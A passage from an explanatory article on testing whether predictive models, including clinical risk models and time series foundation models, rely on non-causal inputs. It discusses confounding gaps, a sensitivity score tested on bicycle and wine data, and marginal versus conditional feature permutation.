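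Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop at another health system, where staff had trained the updated model on local records. Under the definition of sepsis used in training, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when counting only predictions made before the first lactate order. It didn't fall when counting only those made before the first culture or antibiotic order, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because that definition dates the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics.

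Discarding predictions also changes which patients remain, so the drop to 0.75 doesn't measure the model's reliance on orders. In the same comparison, a second accuracy measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests sepsis was more common among the remaining cases. Input replacement avoids this problem by keeping the same patients and outcomes.

### Hiding the ordering pattern from a model

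Deleting the operational inputs before training may not stop a model from using the information in them. D'Amour and colleagues trained an LSTM model without the time of day, and it scored 36.8, slightly above the range of the other 15. They could still recover the time of day from this model's internal state with 85% accuracy, because the remaining inputs contained information about it. Replacing only the timestamp column would therefore miss some of a model's reliance on the hour, which is a reason to shift the whole record.

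Filling in missing test results doesn't fully hide the pattern of test ordering either. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a preprint from June, said that filling the gaps kept its model from exploiting differences in test ordering. The version published in November, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, says the model can still partly access this pattern and adds control analyses to measure how much it contributes.

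*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) takes the opposite approach and models the pattern of test ordering explicitly. Its network learns to predict the patient's survival, when the next laboratory tests will happen, and which of 21 possible tests they will include. In its experiments, this made the survival predictions more robust to changes in how clinicians order tests.

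## General-purpose forecasting models: changing a covariate's planned future

The kidney models reacted differently because training had given them different weights. A time series foundation model can rely on a non-causal input in one forecast and not in the next, even though its weights stay the same. Its developers train it once on a very large collection of series, and users can then forecast a new series by supplying its history, with no further training. Recent models also accept covariates, which are other series supplied alongside the target's history. A shop could enter its past prices and next month's planned prices, then change the planned prices and see how the sales forecast responds.

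Changing a covariate's planned future is a form of input replacement, so the residuals should not change if the covariate has no effect on the target. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested four leading models this way on simulated series whose true effects were known.

### Where the models get the relationship from

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's model, a transformer that alternates between combining information over time within each series and combining information across series at the same point in time. Together, these steps let the model infer from the supplied history how a covariate and the target are related. The developers trained it to do this on synthetic data, which they made by generating separate series and then linking them, with or without a delay.

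TiRex-2 (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a recurrent network. Its training data included groups of series that share hidden drivers, so a covariate could predict the target well without causing it.

*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN-TS, which represents each time step as a table row of calendar features and covariates. A model trained on synthetic tables then predicts the target for the future rows. TabPFN-TS can use only covariates whose future values the user supplies.

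Google's TimesFM-2.5 forecasts one series at a time. An optional layer called XReg fits a linear regression of the target on the covariates within the supplied history, and TimesFM then forecasts the residuals.

All four models infer the relationship between the covariate and the target from the history they receive. If sunscreen and ice-cream sales rose together in that history, the ice-cream forecast can depend on sunscreen sales, whatever data the model was trained on. A developer therefore can't establish with a single test that such a model is free of spurious correlations.

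### The confounding gap

Bai's simulation has a target Y, a covariate X and a confounder Z. Each depends partly on its own previous value:

- Z(t) = 0.6 Z(t−1) + noise
- X(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + α Z(t−1) + noise
- Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + β X(t) + γ Z(t−1) + noise

The strength of the confounding depends on α and γ, and β is the true immediate effect of X on Y. Bai gave each model 512 steps of history and requested two forecasts, one with the original plan for X and one with the plan raised by one standard deviation. Dividing the change in the first forecast step by the increase in X gives the model's implied effect.

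Bai then repeated the comparison with histories in which α was zero, as if an experimenter had set X at random. The confounding gap is the effect implied by the confounded history minus the effect implied by the randomized one. It should be zero, because β is the same in both.

In a simple version of the kiosk example, let sunshine, G, have variance 1. Sunscreen sales are G plus noise of variance 1, and ice-cream sales are G plus separate noise. The covariance between the two kinds of sales is 1 and sunscreen sales have variance 2, so regressing ice-cream sales on sunscreen sales gives a slope of 0.5. If the chemist plans a promotion that will sell two more units of sunscreen, the regression predicts one more unit of ice cream, but ice-cream sales would not change. If the chemist had run promotions at random and they had completely determined sunscreen sales, the slope would be zero, so the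 confounding gap is 0.5.

### Why an accurate forecaster gives the wrong effect

Foundation models learn from records of what happened, and they reduce their error by predicting the average outcome in similar circumstances. In a confounded record, high values of X tend to follow high values of Z, so a higher planned X is evidence of a higher Z, and the best forecast of Y includes Z's effect. That forecast is correct if X rises the way it did in the record, but wrong if someone sets X high regardless of Z.

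Bai proves that for an optimal predictor of this kind, the implied effect equals the true effect plus a confounding term. The term disappears if the predictor uses variables that account for every common cause. Otherwise, the developer has to change the training data.

Bai derives the size of the term for an ordinary least-squares regression. If the user supplies the past of Z but not its future, the regression estimates β and γ correctly, but future values of Z have to be inferred from the planned X. Each extra unit of X raises the inferred Z by g, the covariance of Z(t−1) and X(t) divided by the variance of X, so the implied effect is β + γg. When α and γ are both 1, g is about 0.43, and the implied effect is about 1.43 if the true effect is 1, and 0.43 if the true effect is zero. Supplying the future of Z helps because Z no longer has to be inferred from X, but a longer history doesn't,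 because the confounding isn't a sampling error.

### When the covariate has no effect

Setting β to zero makes X a purely non-causal input, so its correct effect is zero for all nine combinations of α and γ. The table gives the average effect implied by confounded histories over these combinations.

| Model | Past of Z supplied | Past and future of Z supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
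| TiRex-2 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not reported | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Least squares | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Every foundation model in the table failed the test by implying an effect that did not exist. With randomized histories, the same weights passed, and the average implied effects were all between −0.01 and 0.00.

Bai compared forecasts, not residuals, but as in the kidney study, any change in a forecast changes its residual by the same amount. When α and γ are both 1, X has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Raising the planned values of X by that much moves the least-squares forecast by about 1.0, the same as the standard deviation of the noise in Y. The centre of the residual distribution would shift by the same amount.

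The last column is the strongest evidence against the foundation models. Once they have the future of Z, X adds no information about it. Least squares then implied no effect, but TabPFN-TS still implied an effect of 0.44.

### When the covariate has a real effect

Bai ran the main experiment with a true effect of 1. This table gives the average confounding gaps.

| Model | Z hidden | Past of Z supplied | Past and future of Z supplied |
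|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Least squares | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | Not applicable | 0.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| TimesFM-2.5 without XReg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last three rows come from a smaller set of simulations, so their averages aren't directly comparable with the others.

Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had larger gaps than least squares in every column. Bai attributes this to least squares separating the immediate effect of X from whatever carries over through the previous value of Y. A regression that leaves out the previous value attributes both to X, which more than doubles the gap. The gaps for Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and XReg were close to this cruder regression's, and XReg's matched almost exactly because it fits that same regression.

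TabPFN-TS matched ordinary least squares instead. Bai's explanation is that TabPFN-TS is, in effect, a least-squares regression. But the match is still puzzling, because Bai's least-squares regression includes the target's previous value, while Hoo and colleagues deliberately leave past values of the target out of the table they give the model.

Supplying the future of Z reduced the gap for Chronos-2 but not for TiRex-2. Instead, TiRex-2's implied effect from randomized histories fell from 0.97 to 0.63, so the strong new covariate had partly displaced the model's response to X.

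Observational data often can't reveal a causal effect, which is a natural defence of the models. Bai tested this defence with pairs of simulated systems in which X and Y had the same variances and covariance but X had different effects. When Z was hidden, no method could tell the two systems apart, so giving the same answer for both was correct. When the future of Z was supplied, least squares recovered all of the difference between the two effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 only 34%.

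The models' internal representations also contained information that their forecasts did not reflect. A simple classifier using Chronos-2's representations could tell with 96% accuracy whether a history was confounded or randomized.

### Why a gap of zero is not enough

Without XReg, TimesFM-2.5 never uses the covariate, so its gap is zero in every condition. It would pass perfectly when the covariate has no effect. But its forecasts also imply an effect of zero when the true effect is 1, so it resembles the constant predictor in the kiosk example. Bai therefore reports the effect implied by randomized histories alongside the gap. Reporting this effect serves the same purpose as perturbing a causal input as a control.

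A model can also respond to some kinds of covariate but not others. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested models on simulations of machines and other physical systems in which a change in the input affects the output later. TimesFM-2.5 handles covariates through XReg, which uses only the covariate's value at the same moment, so it did no better than predicting that the change would have no effect. TabPFN-TS did equally badly. Chronos-2 predicted changes in the right direction, but only 33% to 80% as large as the true ones.

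When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input, TimesFM-2.5 predicted changes of 81% to 108% of the true size, although its predictions were still inaccurate. The covariate layer had therefore been preventing a response. If replacing a delayed input leaves the residuals unchanged, the analyst needs to check whether the model can respond to delayed inputs.

### Fans and coloured lights

Bai also used measurements from two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose controls drift at random. Because the drift is random, the whole record shows each control's true effect. But within a window of 576 steps, two controls can drift together by chance, so one can act as a confounder. In the wind tunnel, the covariate was the load on the intake fan, the confounder was the load on the exhaust fan, and the target was air pressure.

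The strong confounding seen in the simulations did not appear here. Least squares followed the chance correlation in each window when it lacked the exhaust fan's future values, but not when it had them. The effects implied by Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 barely varied with the correlation, but they were much too small. Chronos-2 implied 33% to 47% of the true effect, and TiRex-2 implied 18% to 22%. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 implied 56% to 84% of the true effect.

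Bai describes this as indifference to the covariate rather than successful adjustment. A weak response can still be safer than a confounded one. When only past values of the exhaust load were supplied, the true effect was 16.4, and the typical error in the implied effect was 34.8 for least squares and 11.3 for Chronos-2. TiRex-2's error of 15.2 was hardly better than the 16.4 of a model that always implied zero effect. Both covariates were real causes, so these experiments don't show how the models would treat a non-causal input in physical data.

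### Further training

Bai tried to repair Chronos-2 by training it further on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomized, which took minutes on a laptop. When every training series had a positive effect, the retrained model's forecasts implied an effect of 0.24 for a covariate with none, even from randomized histories. Adding series with zero and negative effects removed this error.

Retraining all the weights cut the gap by about 80% but made ordinary forecasts worse. On 200 hourly series, the average error rose by 47% and the median error by 10%. Bai reduced this damage by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights, and by mixing in synthetic series like those used in the original training. Over three training runs, the best version of this method cut the gap by 52% when the model was given only Z's past, and by 61% when it was also given Z's future. Forecasting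 error rose by 1% to 3%.

That seemingly large improvement hardly changed the result for a covariate with no effect. With the past of Z supplied, the implied effect fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, about the same as for least squares. With the future of Z supplied, it rose from 0.16 to 0.23.

In the experiments with a true effect of 1, supplying only the past of Z lowered the effect implied by confounded histories from 1.72 to 1.46 and raised the effect implied by randomized histories from 0.75 to 1.01. Half of the reduction in the gap between them therefore came from correcting a response that had been too weak. That correction makes the model better at predicting real effects but doesn't reduce its reliance on non-causal inputs. Retraining all the weights did more, lowering the implied effect of a covariate with no true effect from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also worsened forecasts much more.

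### Covariates that become unreliable

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TimesFM-3, t0 and CITRAS-FM in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*. In one experiment, which is very similar to the residual test, the covariate and the target shared a hidden driver, so the covariate was useful but non-causal. They then replaced the covariate's future values with an unrelated series that fluctuated in the same way. The table gives the average absolute errors.

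| Model | No covariate | Reliable covariate | Unrelated history and future | Reliable history, unrelated future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| t0 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Fitted statistical model | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.24 |

An unrelated future did no harm when the covariate's history was also unrelated, because the history then showed no relationship for the models to use. When the history was reliable, an unrelated future roughly doubled the errors of four of the models. CITRAS-FM's errors rose least, but it had also gained least from the reliable covariate. The statistical model did as badly as most of the foundation models, so the problem isn't specific to foundation models.

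The foundation models also responded to future covariate values that never carried any information. In another experiment, the target was a delayed copy of the covariate, so the history already contained everything needed for the forecast. Changing the covariate's future values still changed the forecasts of all five models. With an exact copy and a delay of eight steps, the forecasts changed by an average of 0.15 for Chronos-2 and 0.16 for TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, for a target with a standard deviation of 1. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same history was unaffected. Yet supplying the uninformative values lowered the error of TimesFM-3 from about 0.80 to 0.70, apparently because the model made better use of the history when it was also given future covariate values.

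In practice, a covariate's future is often itself a forecast. Choi and colleagues had each model predict a covariate, then gave the model its own prediction as if it were the known future. This made the models overconfident on all three real datasets. For wind power, the share of outcomes inside TiRex-2's 80% intervals fell from 84% to 31%. Running the forecast with 100 possible futures for the covariate instead of one raised that share to 80%.

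### New values for real causes

The covariates in Ashok, Parmar and colleagues' *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) are all real causes, so a good model should respond to them. The benchmark has 37,665 tasks built on simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history shows the target responding to earlier changes in the covariates. The model then has to forecast the target's response to a change that either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond the range in the history.

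Skill is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last recorded value. It ranged from 48% to 85% for repeated changes, but from −7% to 50% for new ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model, performed best, but its skill still fell from 85% to 50%. Using the right causes therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts outside the historical range, because a model also has to extend the relationship correctly.

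In *CovNovBench*, Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 88,476 series, including river flows, simulated tumours and intensive-care records. Across six models, error was higher in 52 of 54 comparisons when the planned covariates left their past range or included a treatment absent from the history. Chronos-2 had the lowest errors for rivers, but its error rose from 1.06 to 5.41 when upstream flows went furthest outside their past range.

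These increases reflect more than the models' reliance on the covariates. The benchmark divides each error by the typical step-to-step change in the history, so a flood after a calm period produces a large score even for a model that ignores the upstream gauges. The largest increases, 24-fold to 57-fold, were for simulated tumours that received their first treatment during the forecast, so the models had no earlier treatment from which to infer its effect.

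## Bicycle demand: finding the non-causal inputs when nobody has labelled them

The river, driving and simulation studies all relied on knowing in advance which inputs were non-causal, but analysts often don't know this. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, for separating causal from non-causal inputs in a finished model. The analyst needs data from at least three environments, such as hospitals or laboratories, but no labels or access to the training procedure.

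### How the score works

The analyst chooses one environment as the reference. In each row from another environment e, the analyst replaces input j with a random draw from that input's values in the reference environment, and records how far the prediction moves. The average size of the change is

C(e) = average of |prediction after replacement − prediction before|

The score is the variance of these averages divided by the square of their mean, which is called the squared coefficient of variation:

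NSR = variance of C(e) / (mean of C(e))²

Both the variance and the mean cover every environment except the reference. A score near zero suggests that the input is causal, and a higher score suggests that it is not. If environments differ only in their non-causal inputs, replacing a causal input should have the same average effect in all of them, while replacing a non-causal input should have a larger effect in environments where its values are further from those in the reference.

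Suppose the kiosk owner opens kiosks in two more parks with the same weather, but the scales under the bins there read 2 and 4 units too high. The model is still 0.5X + 0.5S, where X is temperature (variance 1) and S is wrapper weight (variance 3). The first park is the reference.

| | Temperature | Wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, second park | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| Average change, third park | 0.56 | 2.05 |
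| Variance of the two averages | 0 | 0.147 |
| Score | 0 | 0.053 |

Neither formula includes the recorded outcomes, so the score measures changes in predictions, not residuals. It also measures how unevenly the predictions change across environments, not how much they change, so temperature scores zero here even though the predictions clearly depend on it.

### When the score works, and when it fails

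Vlontzos and colleagues prove that causal inputs score exactly zero and non-causal inputs score above zero under these conditions:

- The causal inputs affect the target in the same way in every environment.
- Each causal input has the same distribution in every environment.
- Each environment shifts all the non-causal inputs by a fixed amount, and the environments are not all equally far from the reference.
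- The variables are normally distributed, and the model is linear with a non-zero weight on every input.

The second condition is strict. Invariant causal prediction allows the causes to shift, and the kiosk example showed that such a shift can help identify them, but here a shift produces an error. If the second and third parks were warmer than the first by one and two standard deviations, temperature would score 0.04, and the owner might conclude that it doesn't affect sales.

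With only two environments, the score is always zero, because a single average has no variance. Symmetric shifts cause the same problem. If one scale read 2 units too high and the other 2 units too low, the average change would be 1.29 in both parks and the wrappers would score zero. In simulations with three environments and this kind of symmetry, the score ranked inputs about as well as guessing, or worse. Changing the shifts from 1 and −1 to 1 and −0.4 made the ranking perfect. Using a different reference environment can also help, so Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying each one and keeping the highest score.

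Small shifts are hard to detect because the score falls with the fourth power of the shift. If the largest shift is half a standard deviation, the score is at most about 0.004. In a simulation with 2,000 rows per environment, the score rose above the noise only when the largest shift reached about 0.74 standard deviations.

An input that mixes causal and non-causal signals also gets a low score. Vlontzos and colleagues write that an equal mixture scores one-sixteenth as much as a purely non-causal input. That figure assumes the score is proportional to the fourth power of the non-causal share, which holds only when the share is small. For larger shares, they measured a power of 2.58, which implies about one-sixth.

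Their simplified version of invariant causal prediction, which compares regression intercepts, can in principle detect every shift that their score can. This follows from their own conditions, although they describe the score and invariant causal prediction as complementary, with each detecting shifts that the other misses. The score's advantage was practical, because in simulations with three to five environments the simplified version had only a 0.68 to 0.86 chance of ranking a non-causal input above a causal one.

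### Bicycle rentals in Washington

The main real-world test uses hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals from 2011 and 2012, with weather and calendar data, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* page. Vlontzos and colleagues divided the 17,379 hours into five environments by month. They used domain knowledge to label eight inputs as causal: temperature, feels-like temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather type, hour, working day and holiday. They labelled season, month, day of the week and year as non-causal.

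Some of these labels are debatable. A working day is any day from Monday to Friday that isn't a holiday, so it depends on both the day of the week and the holiday input, but only the holiday input counts as causal. The year may stand in for the growth of the scheme, which no other input records.

Vlontzos and colleagues ranked the inputs by score and calculated what share of the seven most causal-looking ones had a causal label. They tried several versions of the score. The linear version applies the formulas to a linear model. Two others measure an input's influence by the effect of shuffling it or by its SHAP value, instead of by the average change in prediction. SHAP applies the Shapley averaging from the driving study to a model's inputs. They also combined the three rankings. For comparison, they ranked inputs by the size of their weights in LASSO, a regression that shrinks small weights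 to zero. The table also gives the expected result of a random ranking and covers a second dataset, on wine. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen causal input ranks as more causal than a randomly chosen non-causal one.

| Method | Bicycles, top seven | Bicycles, AUC | Wine, top seven | Wine, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
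| Combined | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| LASSO | 0.58 | 0.51 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random ranking | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The best bicycle result is only slightly better than chance. A precision of 0.75 means an average of 5.25 causal inputs in the top seven, compared with 4.67 for a random choice. Vlontzos and colleagues report finding six of the eight causal inputs, but six in the top seven would give a precision of 0.86, not 0.75. Even six would not be strong evidence, because 15% of random choices would include six or more. About one random ranking in six would match the best AUC of 0.69. The score beat LASSO by 17 points, but LASSO did worse than chance.

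The linear version, the one the proof covers, had an AUC of 0.48. The shuffling version did better, but it used a separate random forest for each environment, so it didn't test a single finished model. The SHAP result depended on tuning the forests to explain about 75% of the variation in rentals within each environment. With a fixed setting, its precision fell to 0.66.

Vlontzos and colleagues also used a significance test to classify each input as causal or non-causal. They report 10 of 12 correct, with four false negatives and no false positives. These figures are inconsistent, because four errors leave only eight correct. A positive result in this test means that an input is non-causal. Only four inputs are non-causal, so four false negatives would mean that the test detected none of them and did no better than calling every input causal without looking at the data.

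### Why bicycle data are a poor fit

The average temperature differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments. Vlontzos and colleagues still consider the data suitable because the distributions of hour and working day were stable. But they labelled temperature as causal, so its shift violates the proof's second condition. The day of the week is labelled non-causal, but its distribution hardly changes because every month contains all seven days in nearly equal numbers. The theory therefore predicts a high score for temperature and a low one for the day of the week, both contrary to the labels.

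Earlier work on the same data also treats the weather as changing. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) divides the records by season and assumes that the processes behind temperature, humidity and wind speed differ between seasons. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, tested that paper's method on the data split by month and found its performance highly unstable. They concluded that the process that generates rentals probably varies between environments too, which would violate the proof's first condition.

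Subbaswamy and colleagues then searched the four weather measurements for a subset with a stable relationship to rentals across seasons. They used only humidity and wind speed, even though temperature plausibly affects how many people cycle. They trained models on one season and tested them on the others. The model with all four measurements had a lower average squared error than the stable model (51 against 58), but its errors varied much more (a range of 105 against 35).

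The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio doesn't use the recorded rentals, so it can't show whether the process behind them has changed, though a method based on errors can. *Anchor regression* (2018) treats each day as an environment and compares models by their average squared error on each day. It notes large fluctuations in bicycle use that the weather doesn't explain.

### Wine quality

The wine data come from *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2009). They contain 11 laboratory measurements and tasters' grades for 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines from northern Portugal. Vlontzos and colleagues labelled six of the 11 measurements as causal, so picking measurements at random gives a precision of 0.55. The best version of the score reached 0.57.

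They cite the 2009 paper as the source of these labels, but Cortez and colleagues measured an input's importance by varying it while holding the others at their averages and recording how much a fitted model's output changed. This method measures the model's sensitivity to each input and doesn't establish which inputs make wine taste good.

The environments are also unsuitable. Vlontzos and colleagues defined them by wine type and density. Cortez and colleagues modelled red and white wines separately because their tastes are so different. If the same chemistry affects the grades of red and white wines differently, the proof's first condition fails. Density is also one of the 11 inputs, and it depends on sugar and alcohol, so dividing the wines by density tends to shift those inputs too. Sugar also differs by wine type, averaging 6.4 grams per litre in the whites and 2.5 in the reds.

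Vlontzos and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small environments, which contain 425 to 1,872 wines each. They recommend the linear version for environments with fewer than about 1,000 rows. One dataset with results this close to chance is weak evidence for that advice.

### The model's weight cancels out

For a linear model, the average change C(e) is the size of the input's weight times the average distance between a value from environment e and one from the reference. The variance and the squared mean both contain the squared weight, so it cancels out of the score. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the score can detect a non-causal input even if its weight is small.

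But it also means that the score doesn't show how much a linear model relies on the input. For example, the wrappers score 0.053 in two kiosk models, 0.5X + 0.5S and 0.99X + 0.01S. In the residual test, shuffling the wrappers in the first park raises the residual variance by 1.5 for the first model and by only 0.02 for the second.

An analyst could calculate the same score from the input's values alone, without a model or a target. If the owner trained a linear model to predict umbrella sales from the same inputs, every input would get the same score, even though umbrella sales have different causes. The score can therefore identify causes only if the causal inputs happen to be the stable ones.

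The simulations don't test reliance on a spurious correlation either. In the equations that generate the data, the target depends only on the causal inputs and independent noise. The non-causal inputs are combinations of the causal ones, plus a shift and noise of their own. So, unlike the kiosk's wrappers, they add no information about the target once a model has the causal inputs.

With enough data, ordinary least squares would give the simulated non-causal inputs weights close to zero. In an experiment comparing five types of model on 20,000 rows, these weights would typically be about 0.007 or less if all the noise terms had variance 1. The score still separated the causal inputs from the non-causal ones almost perfectly for every type of model, including least squares. For the random forest, Vlontzos and colleagues chose settings that kept the causal inputs from dominating, so that the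 forest would use the non-causal inputs enough for a meaningful comparison.

### Remaining uses

The score can help find inputs that shift between environments. Suppose several laboratories measure similar samples, and the analyst has good reason to think the causal inputs have the same distribution in every laboratory. A high score would then suggest a difference in equipment or procedure. An input with a low score could still be non-causal, since non-causal inputs can also be stable.

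The average change C(e) is more useful for judging a model because it keeps the weight. For the wrappers, C(e) in the two new parks is 1.29 and 2.05 for the model with a weight of 0.5, but 0.03 and 0.04 for the model with a weight of 0.01. The faulty scales therefore matter much more to the first model. Because the calculation doesn't use outcomes, a hospital could run it on new patients before knowing what happened to them. If an input shifts and has a large effect on predictions, someone who knows the system can judge whether it is a cause. If it isn't, the analyst can run the residual test on it once outcomes are available.

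## How the test can mislead

Even if an analyst has labelled the non-causal inputs correctly, the residual test can give a false alarm or a false pass. A false alarm occurs when the residuals change although the model makes little or no use of the perturbed input on ordinary data. A false pass occurs when the residuals stay the same although the model relies on that input. Both can occur in the kiosk example, where, as before, temperature X has variance 1, sales are Y = X + e, the wrapper weight is S = Y + h, and the best linear model is 0.5X + 0.5S.

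### False alarms from unfamiliar rows

Shuffling the wrapper column pairs some cold, quiet days with the full bins of hot, busy ones. The records contain hardly any such days, so training did little to determine the model's predictions for them. This is harmless for a linear model with the right weights, but a flexible model can predict almost anything on those days.

Suppose a flexible model predicts X when S is within 5 units of X, X + 5 when S is more than 5 units above X, and X − 5 when S is more than 5 units below. In the records, S − X equals e + h, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 and is more than 5 in either direction about one day in 2,500. Two summers would probably contain no such day, and the residual variance is 1.0, the same as for temperature alone. After marginal replacement, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 and is more than 5 in either direction about one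 day in 80. Those days raise the residual variance to 1.31. Conditional replacement keeps the difference in its usual range, and the variance is only 1.01.

This is a false alarm if the owner wants to know whether the model uses the wrappers on ordinary days. But the model would make exactly these errors if someone really tipped random amounts of litter into the bin.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, showed how this happens in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch simulated 200 points with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9, and only the first input affected the target. The forest's predictions roughly followed the first input near the data but depended on both inputs away from it.

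A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average target of the training points in each box. No training points lie in the corner where the first input is high and the second is low, so the box covering that corner takes its average from points at the high end of the data in some trees and the low end in others. Changing the irrelevant input can therefore move a row into a box with a very different average. Neural networks went wrong in another way. Among 100 networks trained on data of this kind, predictions varied more between networks the further the inputs were from the data.

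In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used 2,000 rows and ten inputs with known weights. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, forests and neural networks. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still ranked all the inputs correctly for linear models. For forests and networks, it ranked those two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight.

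*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated this simulation and found the inflation in the forest but not in the neural network, which fitted the data almost perfectly. The size of the problem therefore depends on how well the model extrapolates beyond its data.

They found a much larger effect in house prices from Boston. Their most accurate model was a linear regression that also included the products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the replacement to realistic combinations, the error rose by 0.72. Their random forest was much less affected, probably because it can only average prices in its training data, whereas a product of two inputs can become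 very large when the combination is unusual.

Borgonovo and colleagues also improved the usual method of conditional replacement, which regresses an input on the others and shuffles the residuals. That method can still produce values outside the input's recorded range, so they first convert each input to a normal scale, shuffle the residuals there, and convert back. This is exact if the inputs depend on each other as correlated normal variables do. Fisher and colleagues suggest instead weighting each shuffled row by how likely its combination of inputs is, so that impossible rows don't count.

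Extrapolation also affects methods that estimate what would have happened in a particular case. In *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied causal models that engineers use to trace faults in cloud computing systems. They derived an upper limit on the error of such estimates, and the limit grows with the distance between the faulty data and the normal training data. Their alternative method gives the model only normal inputs. Its error limit depends instead on the amount of noise in the system, so it is more reliable when the noise is small.

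### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement by treating the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. To find an input's effect on the output, the analyst sets that input and leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged. How the real-world quantities affect one another doesn't matter for this question.

The paper's main example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. Shapley values, which divide the credit for each prediction between the inputs, require averaging over the inputs left out of each calculation. The unused second input gets half the credit with conditional averaging and none with marginal averaging.

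This objection is strong against conditional methods that divide up credit, but it doesn't apply directly to the residual test, because replacing an unused input can't change any predictions, however the analyst chooses the new values. The danger in the residual test is a false pass. If the model returned the second input instead, conditional replacement would always draw the existing value, and the test would not detect the model's reliance on the only input it uses. Marginal replacement would change half the predictions.

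Neither side's experiments settle the dispute. Janzing and colleagues tested only linear functions, for which the true contributions are known and unfamiliar combinations of inputs cause no problems. Hooker and Mentch agree that shuffling works well for linear models.

Borgonovo and colleagues take the conditional result as the truth. In the ten-input simulation, the conditional increase is 0.033 for each of the two correlated inputs, so they count the linear model's marginal increase of about 0.167 as an error. But 0.167 is what the 2b² rule gives for an input with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1/12. The linear model has almost exactly the right weights, so its predictions are accurate even for unusual combinations of inputs. The two figures differ because one is a conditional increase and the other is a marginal increase.

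Marginal replacement measures how much the errors would grow if the input lost its connection with everything else, which is 1.5 for the wrappers in the linear kiosk model. Conditional replacement measures how much the model's accuracy depends on information in the input that the other inputs lack, which is 1.0 for the wrappers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that a change in one input should carry through to any inputs it affects. If the owner also counted wasps around the bin, a new wrapper weight would come with a matching wasp count. Of the three methods, this one most closely imitates a real change in the litter, but the analyst has to know how the inputs affect one another.

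*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that the choice matters less for an ideal model. Training would already have removed the influence of any input that adds no information, so shuffling that input would have no effect. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) adds that this holds only if the shuffled rows are combinations that could really occur. The choice therefore matters mostly for imperfect models, which are the ones people need to test.

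*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice between the two depends on the application. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both when inputs are strongly correlated. In its experiments, the agreement between the two rankings of inputs ranged from about 0.5 for Californian house prices to 0.8 for insurance, where 1 means identical. The biggest changes involved pairs such as latitude and longitude. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers marginal, conditional and knockoff replacement, so running more than one takes little extra work.

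A gap between the marginal and conditional results doesn't prove extrapolation, since the linear kiosk model has one too. Comparing the predictions before and after replacement gives a better indication. When Borgonovo and colleagues plotted them for the Boston regression, free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme values that the restricted version removed. In a related calculation, the regression predicted a price of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8.

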